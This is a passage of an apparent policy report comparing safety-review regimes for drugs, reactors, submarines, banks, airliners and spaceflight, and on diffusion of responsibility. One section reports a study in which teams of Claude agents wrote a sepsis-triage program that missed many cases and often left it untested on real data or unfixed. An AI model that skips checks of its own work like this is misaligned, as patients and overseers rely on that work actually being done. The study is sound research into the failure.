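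It is harder to tell whether the rushed decisions were worse. In March 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, against 3 per cent of other drugs. A serious problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the most severe kind on an American drug label. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that the agency's own records had missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

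The gap shrank from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed warnings make a large difference to the size of the gap.

The 2012 paper extended the analysis to drugs approved up to 2007 and accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but that estimate is less certain because withdrawals are rare. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the problem arises at the end of a review, when staff have to settle the wording of the label and plans for managing risks.

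FDA reviewers may need longer for difficult drugs, so approvals of these drugs would bunch near the deadline, and the drugs would have more problems whatever the agency did. This is probably part of the explanation but not all of it, because the most difficult drugs should also overrun the deadline, and late approvals are in the comparison group.

An FDA economist and two co-authors (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) rejected the result in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative causes. After they corrected the data and added those causes, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an interest in defending its decisions, as Carpenter did in defending his published finding. However, later data on new treatments again showed more safety problems among approvals made near the deadline, though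 the difference was smaller. In the same data, the drugs reviewed fastest had fewer problems than average, presumably because the evidence for them was clear.

A deadline with a penalty probably makes decisions just before it somewhat worse. This evidence does not show that faster review is dangerous in general, or that the 33-month reviews of 1991 produced safer drugs than the 19-month reviews of 2001. Psychiatric Times reported that Carpenter and his 2008 co-authors thought more staff and less reliance on deadlines could keep reviews fast without the added risk. The queue example supports this, since spare places at a meeting save time without rushing anyone's decision.

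### Reading the data as it arrives

In an ordinary drug review, the company finishes its trials and then submits all the data in one application. During the Covid-19 pandemic, European regulators reviewed vaccine data in instalments while the trials were still running. They call this rolling review, and it is a clear case of parallel review.

The European Medicines Agency began to examine data on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 6 October 2020. The companies applied formally on 1 December, and the agency recommended approval on 21 December. The review took about eleven weeks, less than three of them after the application. Most of it took place before the companies had finished gathering their evidence. The agency's normal timetable allows up to 210 days for assessment, not counting the time companies spend answering questions.

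The reviews were fast partly because they started early, but also because regulators put Covid-19 vaccines ahead of other work and the trial results were unusually clear. Starting early also meant that reviewers spent time on products that never reached the market. CureVac, a German company, withdrew its first vaccine in October 2021 after eight months of rolling review. Waiting for the trials to finish before starting the review would have avoided much of that work, but in a pandemic, faster approval was worth a few wasted months of reviewers' time.

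European regulators also used rolling review for the AstraZeneca vaccine, which doctors found in March 2021 caused a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. The disorder came to light through monitoring after approval, because trials with tens of thousands of participants were too small to reveal it. Another few months reviewing the same data would probably not have helped.

A frontier developer could copy the method fairly easily by letting reviewers see test results during training instead of sending them a finished report. A government that tests models voluntarily could do the same. Reviewers would need enough freedom to say no after months of working beside the developers, and the company would have to accept that some reviews end without approval.

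### Licensing a reactor

Nuclear reactors are the usual example of a technology held back by regulation. In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, authorised a construction permit for a plant in Wyoming designed by TerraPower. It had not approved a commercial reactor for construction in almost ten years. The dates in NRC (2026) show where the time went.

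TerraPower applied in March 2024, after years of preparatory work with the regulator. NRC staff accepted the application in May and finished their technical review in less than 18 months. They published the environmental statement in October 2025 and the safety evaluation in December, and the commissioners approved the application on 4 March 2026. The process took two years, including five or six months outside the technical review. Not all of those months were spent waiting, because they included an initial check of the application and a mandatory hearing.

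The two-year permit review delayed the plant by less than two years because some steps ran in parallel, though the earlier preparation also took time. World Nuclear News' *Final safety evaluation completed for Wyoming advanced reactor* reports that an independent committee of reactor experts sent the commissioners its own review in mid-November, before the staff published their evaluation. TerraPower also began building the non-nuclear parts of the plant in June 2024. It expects to finish in 2030 and still needs a separate licence to operate.

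The NRC had planned to take 27 months. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that this was the seventh recent review of an advanced reactor and that all seven finished on time or early. These results are better than the regulator's reputation suggests, but they exclude designs that companies never submitted because they expected a long and expensive review.

Regulation can raise construction costs as well as delay licensing, because rules can require thicker walls, more inspections or changes halfway through building. MIT researchers found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987. They blamed safety rules for only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings, which keep radioactive material inside after an accident. Some of the supervision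 may have been a response to safety rules, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the increase regulation caused, but they make it implausible that slow paperwork alone was responsible.

The two sides in American politics disagree along the same lines. In Camacho (2026), *How the NRC lost its independence*, a White House spokesperson says that regulation has stifled nuclear energy for decades. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replies that cheap natural gas and a lack of financing explain much of the failure to build nuclear plants. He calls the government's current policy an experiment that will test whether regulation was to blame.

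### Faster reviews and a less independent regulator

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. The agency had already been reviewing TerraPower's application for a year. In July it set an earlier target for finishing that review, the end of the year, and missed it by three months. The order may have saved some time, but the agency was already getting faster before it.

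The new rules took longer. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The first major reactor rule under the order became final only in October 2026. It lets companies support an application with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has authorised. Applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

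A second rule, about hearings, followed on 30 October. People who object to a reactor can ask for a hearing. These hearings often took years, and they used to begin only after the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026) explains that they will now begin as soon as practicable after the agency admits an objection, and run alongside the review. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, without changing its safety standards. If the NRC has enough staff to do both jobs at once, the change should save time without weakening scrutiny. The rule applies only to new cases, so there are no results yet.

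The president's programme also added an approver. Since February 2025, a White House office has had to review the NRC's significant draft rules before the agency can publish them. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025. It went to the White House in July, and Camacho found it was still there the following February. Judi Greenwald, who heads a think tank that favours nuclear power, complained that the government was adding hurdles while shortening the time for outside experts to comment.

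The changes at the NRC itself are more serious. Congress split nuclear regulation from promotion in the 1970s because one agency had handled both badly. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. The NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff within a year. Three officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the Department of Energy or the White House.

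In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of most such commissions at will. The case concerned a different agency, but The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) concludes that the NRC has lost its protection too. The essay argues that accidents are now more likely unless others compensate. Courts can still enforce the law's safety requirements, insurers can charge careless operators more, and Congress can hold hearings. But courts usually act after the regulator has issued a licence, and many companies have relied on the NRC for so long that they have lost the skill to analyse risks themselves. This prediction is plausible, but the essay does not estimate how much the risk has risen.

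The NRC's leaders deny that they have become less careful. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the TerraPower review rigorous and independent. His predecessor, David Wright, told senators in September 2025 that an Energy Department lawyer had wanted the NRC to "rubber-stamp" designs that other departments had approved, and that Wright had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the lawyer was only proposing that the agencies review designs at the same time. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement. Simultaneous review saves time if the NRC can still reach a different answer, but otherwise it becomes a formality.

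The drug evidence is a reason to worry about the deadline in particular. The FDA risked losing money if it was late, whereas NRC commissioners may fear losing their jobs if they slow an approval, as the Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans* describes. Wright said he would make the right decision regardless, and he may well have meant it, but the drug studies suggest that people can rush the last stage of a review without intending to approve anything unsafe.

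It will take a long time to learn whether the changes made reactors less safe. Serious accidents were rare under the old system, so ten years without one would prove little, and a single accident could delay the industry by more than all the time saved in licensing. Licensing decisions will provide evidence sooner. If approvals start to cluster in the seventeenth and eighteenth months, or if the NRC never disagrees with the Energy Department about a design, the faster process has probably reduced scrutiny.

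## When have independent checks prevented disasters?

Decades-old safety programmes currently provide better evidence than the new reactor rules. The US Navy has certified its submarines under much the same rules since 1963, and NASA has studied those rules as a model for human spaceflight.

### Three offices that can stop a submarine

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best guess in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, where salt water short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice seems to have blocked the air pipes.

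The Navy already had evidence of bad joints. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, provided the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14 per cent, or roughly 20, were below standard. If the rest were no better, the submarine had more than 400 weak joints. Someone with the power to keep Thresher in port until workers had tested the others might have saved it.

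The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let a flooded submarine return to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

By 2003, three offices at the Navy's engineering headquarters shared authority over these parts. The programme manager runs the construction or overhaul and answers for its cost and schedule. The technical authority, a group of engineers, sets the standards, and only it can approve exceptions, so a manager who is running late can't waive a requirement. The safety and quality office audits the shipyards, the contractors and headquarters itself.

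Before a submarine starts sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official. The other two offices must attend and agree, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. After the trials, a second review decides whether the submarine may operate without restrictions.

All three offices belong to the same Navy command. The official who certifies a submarine after a major overhaul also heads the directorate that contains the safety office and the technical authority's representative. The reviewers are therefore independent of the programme manager but not of the Navy, which makes SUBSAFE more an example of strong internal checks than of outside oversight.

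According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, but Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the programme would not have saved it. Experts still dispute why it sank.

This comparison exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats or happened during the world wars. Between 1945 and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines at sea: Cochino after a battery explosion, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost six or seven in the next 40 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 per cent. Submarines therefore almost certainly became safer.

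It is less clear that SUBSAFE was the reason. Of the three post-war losses, only Thresher's was clearly the kind the programme exists to prevent. If such losses had continued at the same rate of one in 18 years, the Navy could have expected about 2.2 in the next 40 years, with an 11 per cent chance of none. The Navy also made many other changes after 1963. It restricted how deep its submarines could dive until it understood the accident, revised its designs and operating procedures, and gradually retired its diesel boats.

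The safety office can't explain all of SUBSAFE's safety record either, because the Navy made the office independent only in 1985. By then SUBSAFE had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine, although it had used audits from the beginning. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they had started treating standards as goals. The independent office may have done more to keep a good programme from getting worse than to create it.

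In January 2005, USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision crushed its bow and killed one sailor, but the crew surfaced and sailed back to Guam. SUBSAFE certifies a submarine's ability to stay watertight and return to the surface. This is only one case, but it tested those safeguards more directly than years of uneventful patrols could.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

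Submarine accidents are too rare for much statistical analysis, but the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 put many banks under strain at the same time. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether banks with stronger risk departments fared better. Their sample of 72 American bank holding companies held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

The researchers measured the strength of a bank's risk department using six facts from its public filings. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average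 committee. The researchers combined the six into an index, using a statistical method that gave the most weight to measures that tended to rise and fall together.

Pay is probably a better measure of power than a job title, though it may seem crude. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or someone in an equivalent role, but a year later fewer than half had one among their five best-paid executives.

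Ellul and Yerramilli mainly studied tail risk, the danger of very large losses, which they measured by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days each year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11 per cent less tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. In data from 1995 to 2010, a rise of the same size in a bank's own score went with 13 per cent less tail risk the following year, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.1 per cent on the worst days instead of 4.7 per cent. That reduction is useful, but too small to save a bank that has put all its money into bad mortgages.

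Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power, so the officers may not have caused the difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banks with the largest losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk departments over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk seems hard to change, even after a bad experience.

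To get around this problem, the researchers predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk departments between 1998 and 2000. A bank can't control what its peers do, so its own caution should not affect the prediction. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk. But banks of similar size also share things such as regulators and types of business, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The researchers concluded only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole relationship.

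The study also doesn't clearly show how strong risk departments helped. The obvious explanation is that they kept their banks away from the riskiest mortgage-backed securities. Banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of these, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American banking law, came closer to an experiment. It required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them.

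CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) covers a later version of the study, with data up to 2018. In 120 variations of the test, risk fell significantly in 3 per cent, rose significantly in 14 per cent and showed no clear change in the rest. The researchers concluded that the new committees and officers had no causal effect on risk. Consistent with this, JPMorgan Chase had a risk committee and a chief risk officer when a flawed trading strategy lost it about $6 billion in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012).

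The two studies can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk officer had, while the Dodd-Frank research tested what happened when the law forced a bank to create the position. A bank can comply by appointing someone its traders ignore. Balasubramanyan and colleagues themselves suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having an officer or a committee.

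*Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) offers another explanation and argues that a good committee can be valuable even if the bank's risk does not fall. Banks earn money by taking risks, so a committee might help its bank take the right ones, and sometimes more of them. This argument is weaker for a reactor or a new virus, because much of the harm would fall on people who had no share in the profit.

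### A regulator that relied on Boeing

A new airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Formally, this was a much stronger check on Boeing than any risk officer is on a bank, but the FAA had long authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that congressional investigators found this arrangement had compromised the FAA's oversight. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, about four in ten respondents reported undue pressure.

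The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air plane triggered MCAS, a piece of flight-control software. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut power to the system. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about them. The next day, on flight 610, the same fault triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots fought it until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading triggered the software four times on Ethiopian Airlines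 flight 302, and that crash killed 157 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed bad engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The committee had already found, Good Morning America reported, that Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. This made MCAS seem less new and helped Boeing avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training.

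The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but a less partisan inquiry reached similar conclusions. In October 2019, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and important FAA staff did not know. Because regulators in other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval, their certificates rested on the same incomplete information. Their errors were therefore correlated with the FAA's, and the separate certificates added little protection.

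After the first crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Three months later, a second plane crashed. Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because by then the FAA had its own analysis and the power to ground the plane.

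The FAA eventually grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020. By January 2020, Boeing expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion. A fuller review of MCAS that delayed the original certification by three months would have been worthwhile for the time saved alone if it reduced the chance of such a grounding by 15 percentage points. If we also count the money and the 346 deaths, a much smaller reduction would have been enough.

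There is a reasonable case for delegation, though. The FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. No accident killed a passenger on a large American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, and the FAA delegated a lot of work throughout that period. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work, forbids companies to interfere with those employees, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems.

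### NASA borrows from the Navy

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the damage, but managers did not pursue the request. The investigation board found "blocked or ineffective communications channels", flawed analysis and weak leadership, according to Spaceflight Now. It also concluded that NASA had never really understood the lessons of the 1986 Challenger disaster.

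The accident had an underlying organisational cause as well as the bad decisions made during the flight. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, so managers who wanted to launch could also approve departures from those requirements. The original design did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had hit it on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem.

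The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and for deciding on every waiver, but not for cost or schedule. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The proposal closely resembled the Navy's arrangement, and Sullivan was describing SUBSAFE to a congressional hearing on this recommendation. According to SpaceNews, the board had advised NASA to look at several models, and the witnesses also included the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges*, from the same hearing, notes that several earlier panels, including the one that investigated Challenger, had made similar recommendations.

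NASA created the authority within two years and put it under the agency's chief engineer. Individual engineers were given formal responsibility for particular systems, as in the Navy. In 2006, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved most of this work into the engineering departments of NASA's regional centres. The engineers still had a chain of command and funding separate from the projects they reviewed, but they were closer to those projects than the board had proposed.

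That June, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He accepted some risk to the shuttle, but argued that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would add to schedule pressure later. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because they agreed that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery returned safely.

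During Columbia's last flight, the engineers' worries did not reach anyone who would act on them. This time, the objections reached the top of the agency in writing, and Griffin had to explain why he overruled them. That was an improvement, but he was also responsible for the schedule, so the technical authority had less power than a SUBSAFE office, which can hold up a certification until someone resolves the problem.

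The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate 22 safe flights in a row would happen about 68 per cent of the time. NASA also redesigned the tank, inspected each shuttle in orbit and planned rescue missions. The later record is therefore encouraging, but it is very weak evidence that the technical authority made flights safer.

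### Does preventing an accident speed up a field?

An accident often delays a single programme. After Columbia, the shuttles stayed on the ground for 29 months. They flew once, then stayed on the ground for almost another year because the foam problem had returned. An accident affects an entire field differently, because other teams can continue and the accident may only add to problems the field already had.

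Gene therapy, which treats disease by delivering genes into a patient's cells, had a major setback in September 1999. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disease, had volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers infused him with a modified cold virus that carried the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted severely, and he died four days later.

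A federal advisory committee had already reviewed the trial in 1995, and the FDA had allowed it to proceed. The FDA could stop the trial but depended on the researchers to report problems. It later found that they had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers. Under the trial's own rules, those reactions should have stopped it. Gelsinger's blood ammonia was also above the limit for taking part when he received the treatment. The lead scientist had founded a company that stood to benefit from the research, and he and the university both held shares in it.

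The FDA halted the institute's human trials in January 2000. Investors and young scientists left the field, and no gene therapy won approval in the United States until 2017. The delay had several causes, although people often attribute all 18 years to one death. In 1995, a panel set up by the National Institutes of Health had concluded that no trial had yet clearly shown that gene therapy worked, and that researchers had oversold it. In 2002, children in a French trial began to develop leukaemia because a different kind of virus had switched on a cancer gene. American regulators paused more than two dozen trials in response.

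The setback may have done some good, because researchers worked harder to find safer viruses. The first approved American treatment that delivered a gene directly into the body used one of these, as do several later ones. A proper halt to the Pennsylvania trial might have led scientists to safer viruses without a death. It would probably have saved the field some years, but far fewer than 18, because the early methods did not work well enough.

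Nuclear power is a weaker example of independent checks preventing disasters than people usually assume. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades.

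However, orders had collapsed well before the accident, so it can't have caused the fall. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates were high, and construction was getting more expensive. The accident probably made a recovery harder, and it certainly affected plants already under construction, because the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then required expensive changes. France, meanwhile, kept building reactors through the 1980s.

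A better check could well have prevented this accident. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. In early 1978, an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions. The company still had not sent them to its customers when the accident happened 13 months later.

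The remaining American nuclear plants became more productive after 1979, even as scrutiny increased. The industry founded its own inspection body, whose engineers visit every plant and compare its performance with the best. In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year. By the early 2000s they produced about 90 per cent. Changes in ownership and shorter refuelling stops also contributed, but it is hard to argue from these figures that closer inspection made the plants less efficient.

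Preventing an accident therefore seems to help a field most when the technology already works and customers want it, because an accident can then stop useful activity for a long time, as it did with the 737 MAX. A clean safety record will not save a field that is struggling for technical or financial reasons.

### Engineers, evidence and the power to refuse

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries to draw lessons for AI. They argue that auditors need independence, resources, competence and access to evidence, but they did not measure which systems worked best. The cases here suggest how these requirements apply in practice.

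A reviewer with its own engineers can reach an opinion without relying on the developer's. The Navy's technical authority consists of specialists who are each responsible for decisions in a particular area. This expertise is hard to maintain. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but, after departures, had gained only 300, and that he was worried about its ability to supervise submarine work properly. A regulator that loses its own experts has to rely on the company's staff, so it can lose its independence without any change in the law.

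Those engineers also need the raw evidence. SUBSAFE requires signed records of individual welds, materials and tests, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy won't certify the work, however skilled the people who did it. The programme's auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment themselves. The FAA and the FDA could have stopped the projects they were reviewing but did not know that they should, because the FAA did not know how much MCAS had changed and the FDA did not hear promptly about the earlier liver reactions.

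Finally, the project manager must not be able to override a refusal. A SUBSAFE manager can't waive a standard to meet a deadline, whereas the shuttle's managers could accept foam strikes and keep flying. The same difference may explain why banks with well-paid, executive-rank risk officers tend to be safer, while legally requiring banks to appoint risk officers apparently changed nothing. Someone more senior may still have to settle a dispute, as Griffin did, but should have to do so openly and answer for the result.

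Even with engineers, an alarming analysis and the power to ground the 737 MAX, the FAA chose to wait in December 2018. SUBSAFE's reviewers have an easier decision in one respect, because they compare a submarine with a written standard and refuse to certify it if it falls short. The FAA had to judge how much risk was tolerable for a few more months, while airlines were already flying hundreds of the planes. A reviewer is more likely to say no if everyone has agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure.

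## When does sharing responsibility make a system less safe?

Reviewers may leave the checking to each other, even when they have the expertise, evidence and power to refuse approval. This diffusion of responsibility can cancel the benefit of an extra reviewer. It also makes failures harder to learn from, because nobody in particular has to explain them.

### Five witnesses to a seizure

Psychologists began to study this in the 1960s, after newspapers reported that 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Later research found the story exaggerated, but it prompted the experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Students sat alone in small rooms and talked over an intercom with what they thought were other students, but the other voices were recordings. In one recording, a person choked and begged for help and seemed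 to be having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four more people were listening.

| Other listeners | Students who reported the seizure before the victim was cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
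| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one of n listeners acts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each listener's chance of acting. Four more listeners added nothing to the victim's chance of getting help by that point. If all five had been as likely to act as a lone listener, the chance would have been over 99.9 per cent. Help would also have come later, since about half of the lone listeners had acted after 45 seconds and nobody in the largest group had.

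The students who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané suggest that each felt less pressure to act, expected a smaller share of any blame, and could assume someone else was already getting help.

The groups were small, with 13 to 26 students each, and people behave differently when they can see each other. In 2020, Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present. A committee member who reads test results alone, without knowing how closely her colleagues have read them, is in a situation more like the students'.

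### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among AI agents. The researchers asked versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

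With the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed missed patients less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. These differences accounted for an estimated 84 per cent of the average gap. The figure is a statistical estimate because the researchers observed the behaviour and did not assign it.

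Requiring a reviewer to approve every piece of work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety, or making them report concerns to the manager, did not reliably close it either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's code, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager gave everyone before the work began.

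The evidence was weaker in a second task, where the agents had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap was only 3 to 17 points, and missing checks explained little of it. A safety lead alone made almost no difference, but combining one with a specification still helped.

Experiments on agents like these can't measure how often human committees fail. The agents have no careers to protect, every member of a team ran on the same model, and developers train them to stay within their assigned tasks. They also learned from human writing, so any resemblance to people may be partly imitation. However, fear of losing a job can't explain what they did. This suggests that dividing up the work can be enough to leave nobody checking the whole, which is worth testing on people. The result is more directly relevant to companies that already give work to teams of agents, though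 Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude.

### Many hands or one person

Suppose the AI model from the start of this report helps someone attack a hospital. The testers wrote an accurate but dull summary, the committee asked for one extra test when it needed two, and the board trusted the committee. Each made a small mistake, and no single mistake seems bad enough to deserve the blame for the attack. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials.

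Thompson wanted to ask what each person contributed to a mistake, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses their part in it. He objected to automatically blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had nothing to do with the mistake, and to blaming the whole organisation, which lets individuals escape blame. An official who could have foreseen a colleague's mistake may share the blame for it.

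Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than three decades, wanted it to be clear who was responsible before anything went wrong. He held that responsibility can rest only with one person, who may share or delegate it but still has all of it. He argued that if you can't point to the person responsible when something fails, nobody was ever really responsible.

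Rickover's programme had plenty of checks, even though it made one person responsible. His own representatives at the shipyards reported directly to him, and civilian reactor experts reviewed new designs. He used these checks to inform the person responsible, and nobody could cite them to avoid responsibility.

Under Rickover's rule, one person who is responsible for both the schedule and safety may sacrifice safety to meet the schedule. The Navy's submarine safety programme avoids this by making one official responsible for the schedule and others responsible for the standards. This is consistent with most of what Rickover wanted, as long as one identifiable person is responsible for each question.

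Chains of vetoes make such ownership harder. Srinivasan and colleagues discuss a theoretical paper by Naumov and Tao (2025), which treats responsibility as diffused when several agents could each have prevented an outcome. By that definition, responsibility is diffused whenever a chain of veto holders wrongly approves something, because each of them could have stopped it. Naumov and Tao find that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent this diffusion.

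### Backups that add risk

Engineers often add a backup in case a part fails. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that backups can make an organisation less safe. The backups may all fail together, as reviewers do when they tend to make the same mistakes. People may shirk because someone else is on duty, or take more risks because they feel protected. A backup can also cause an accident.

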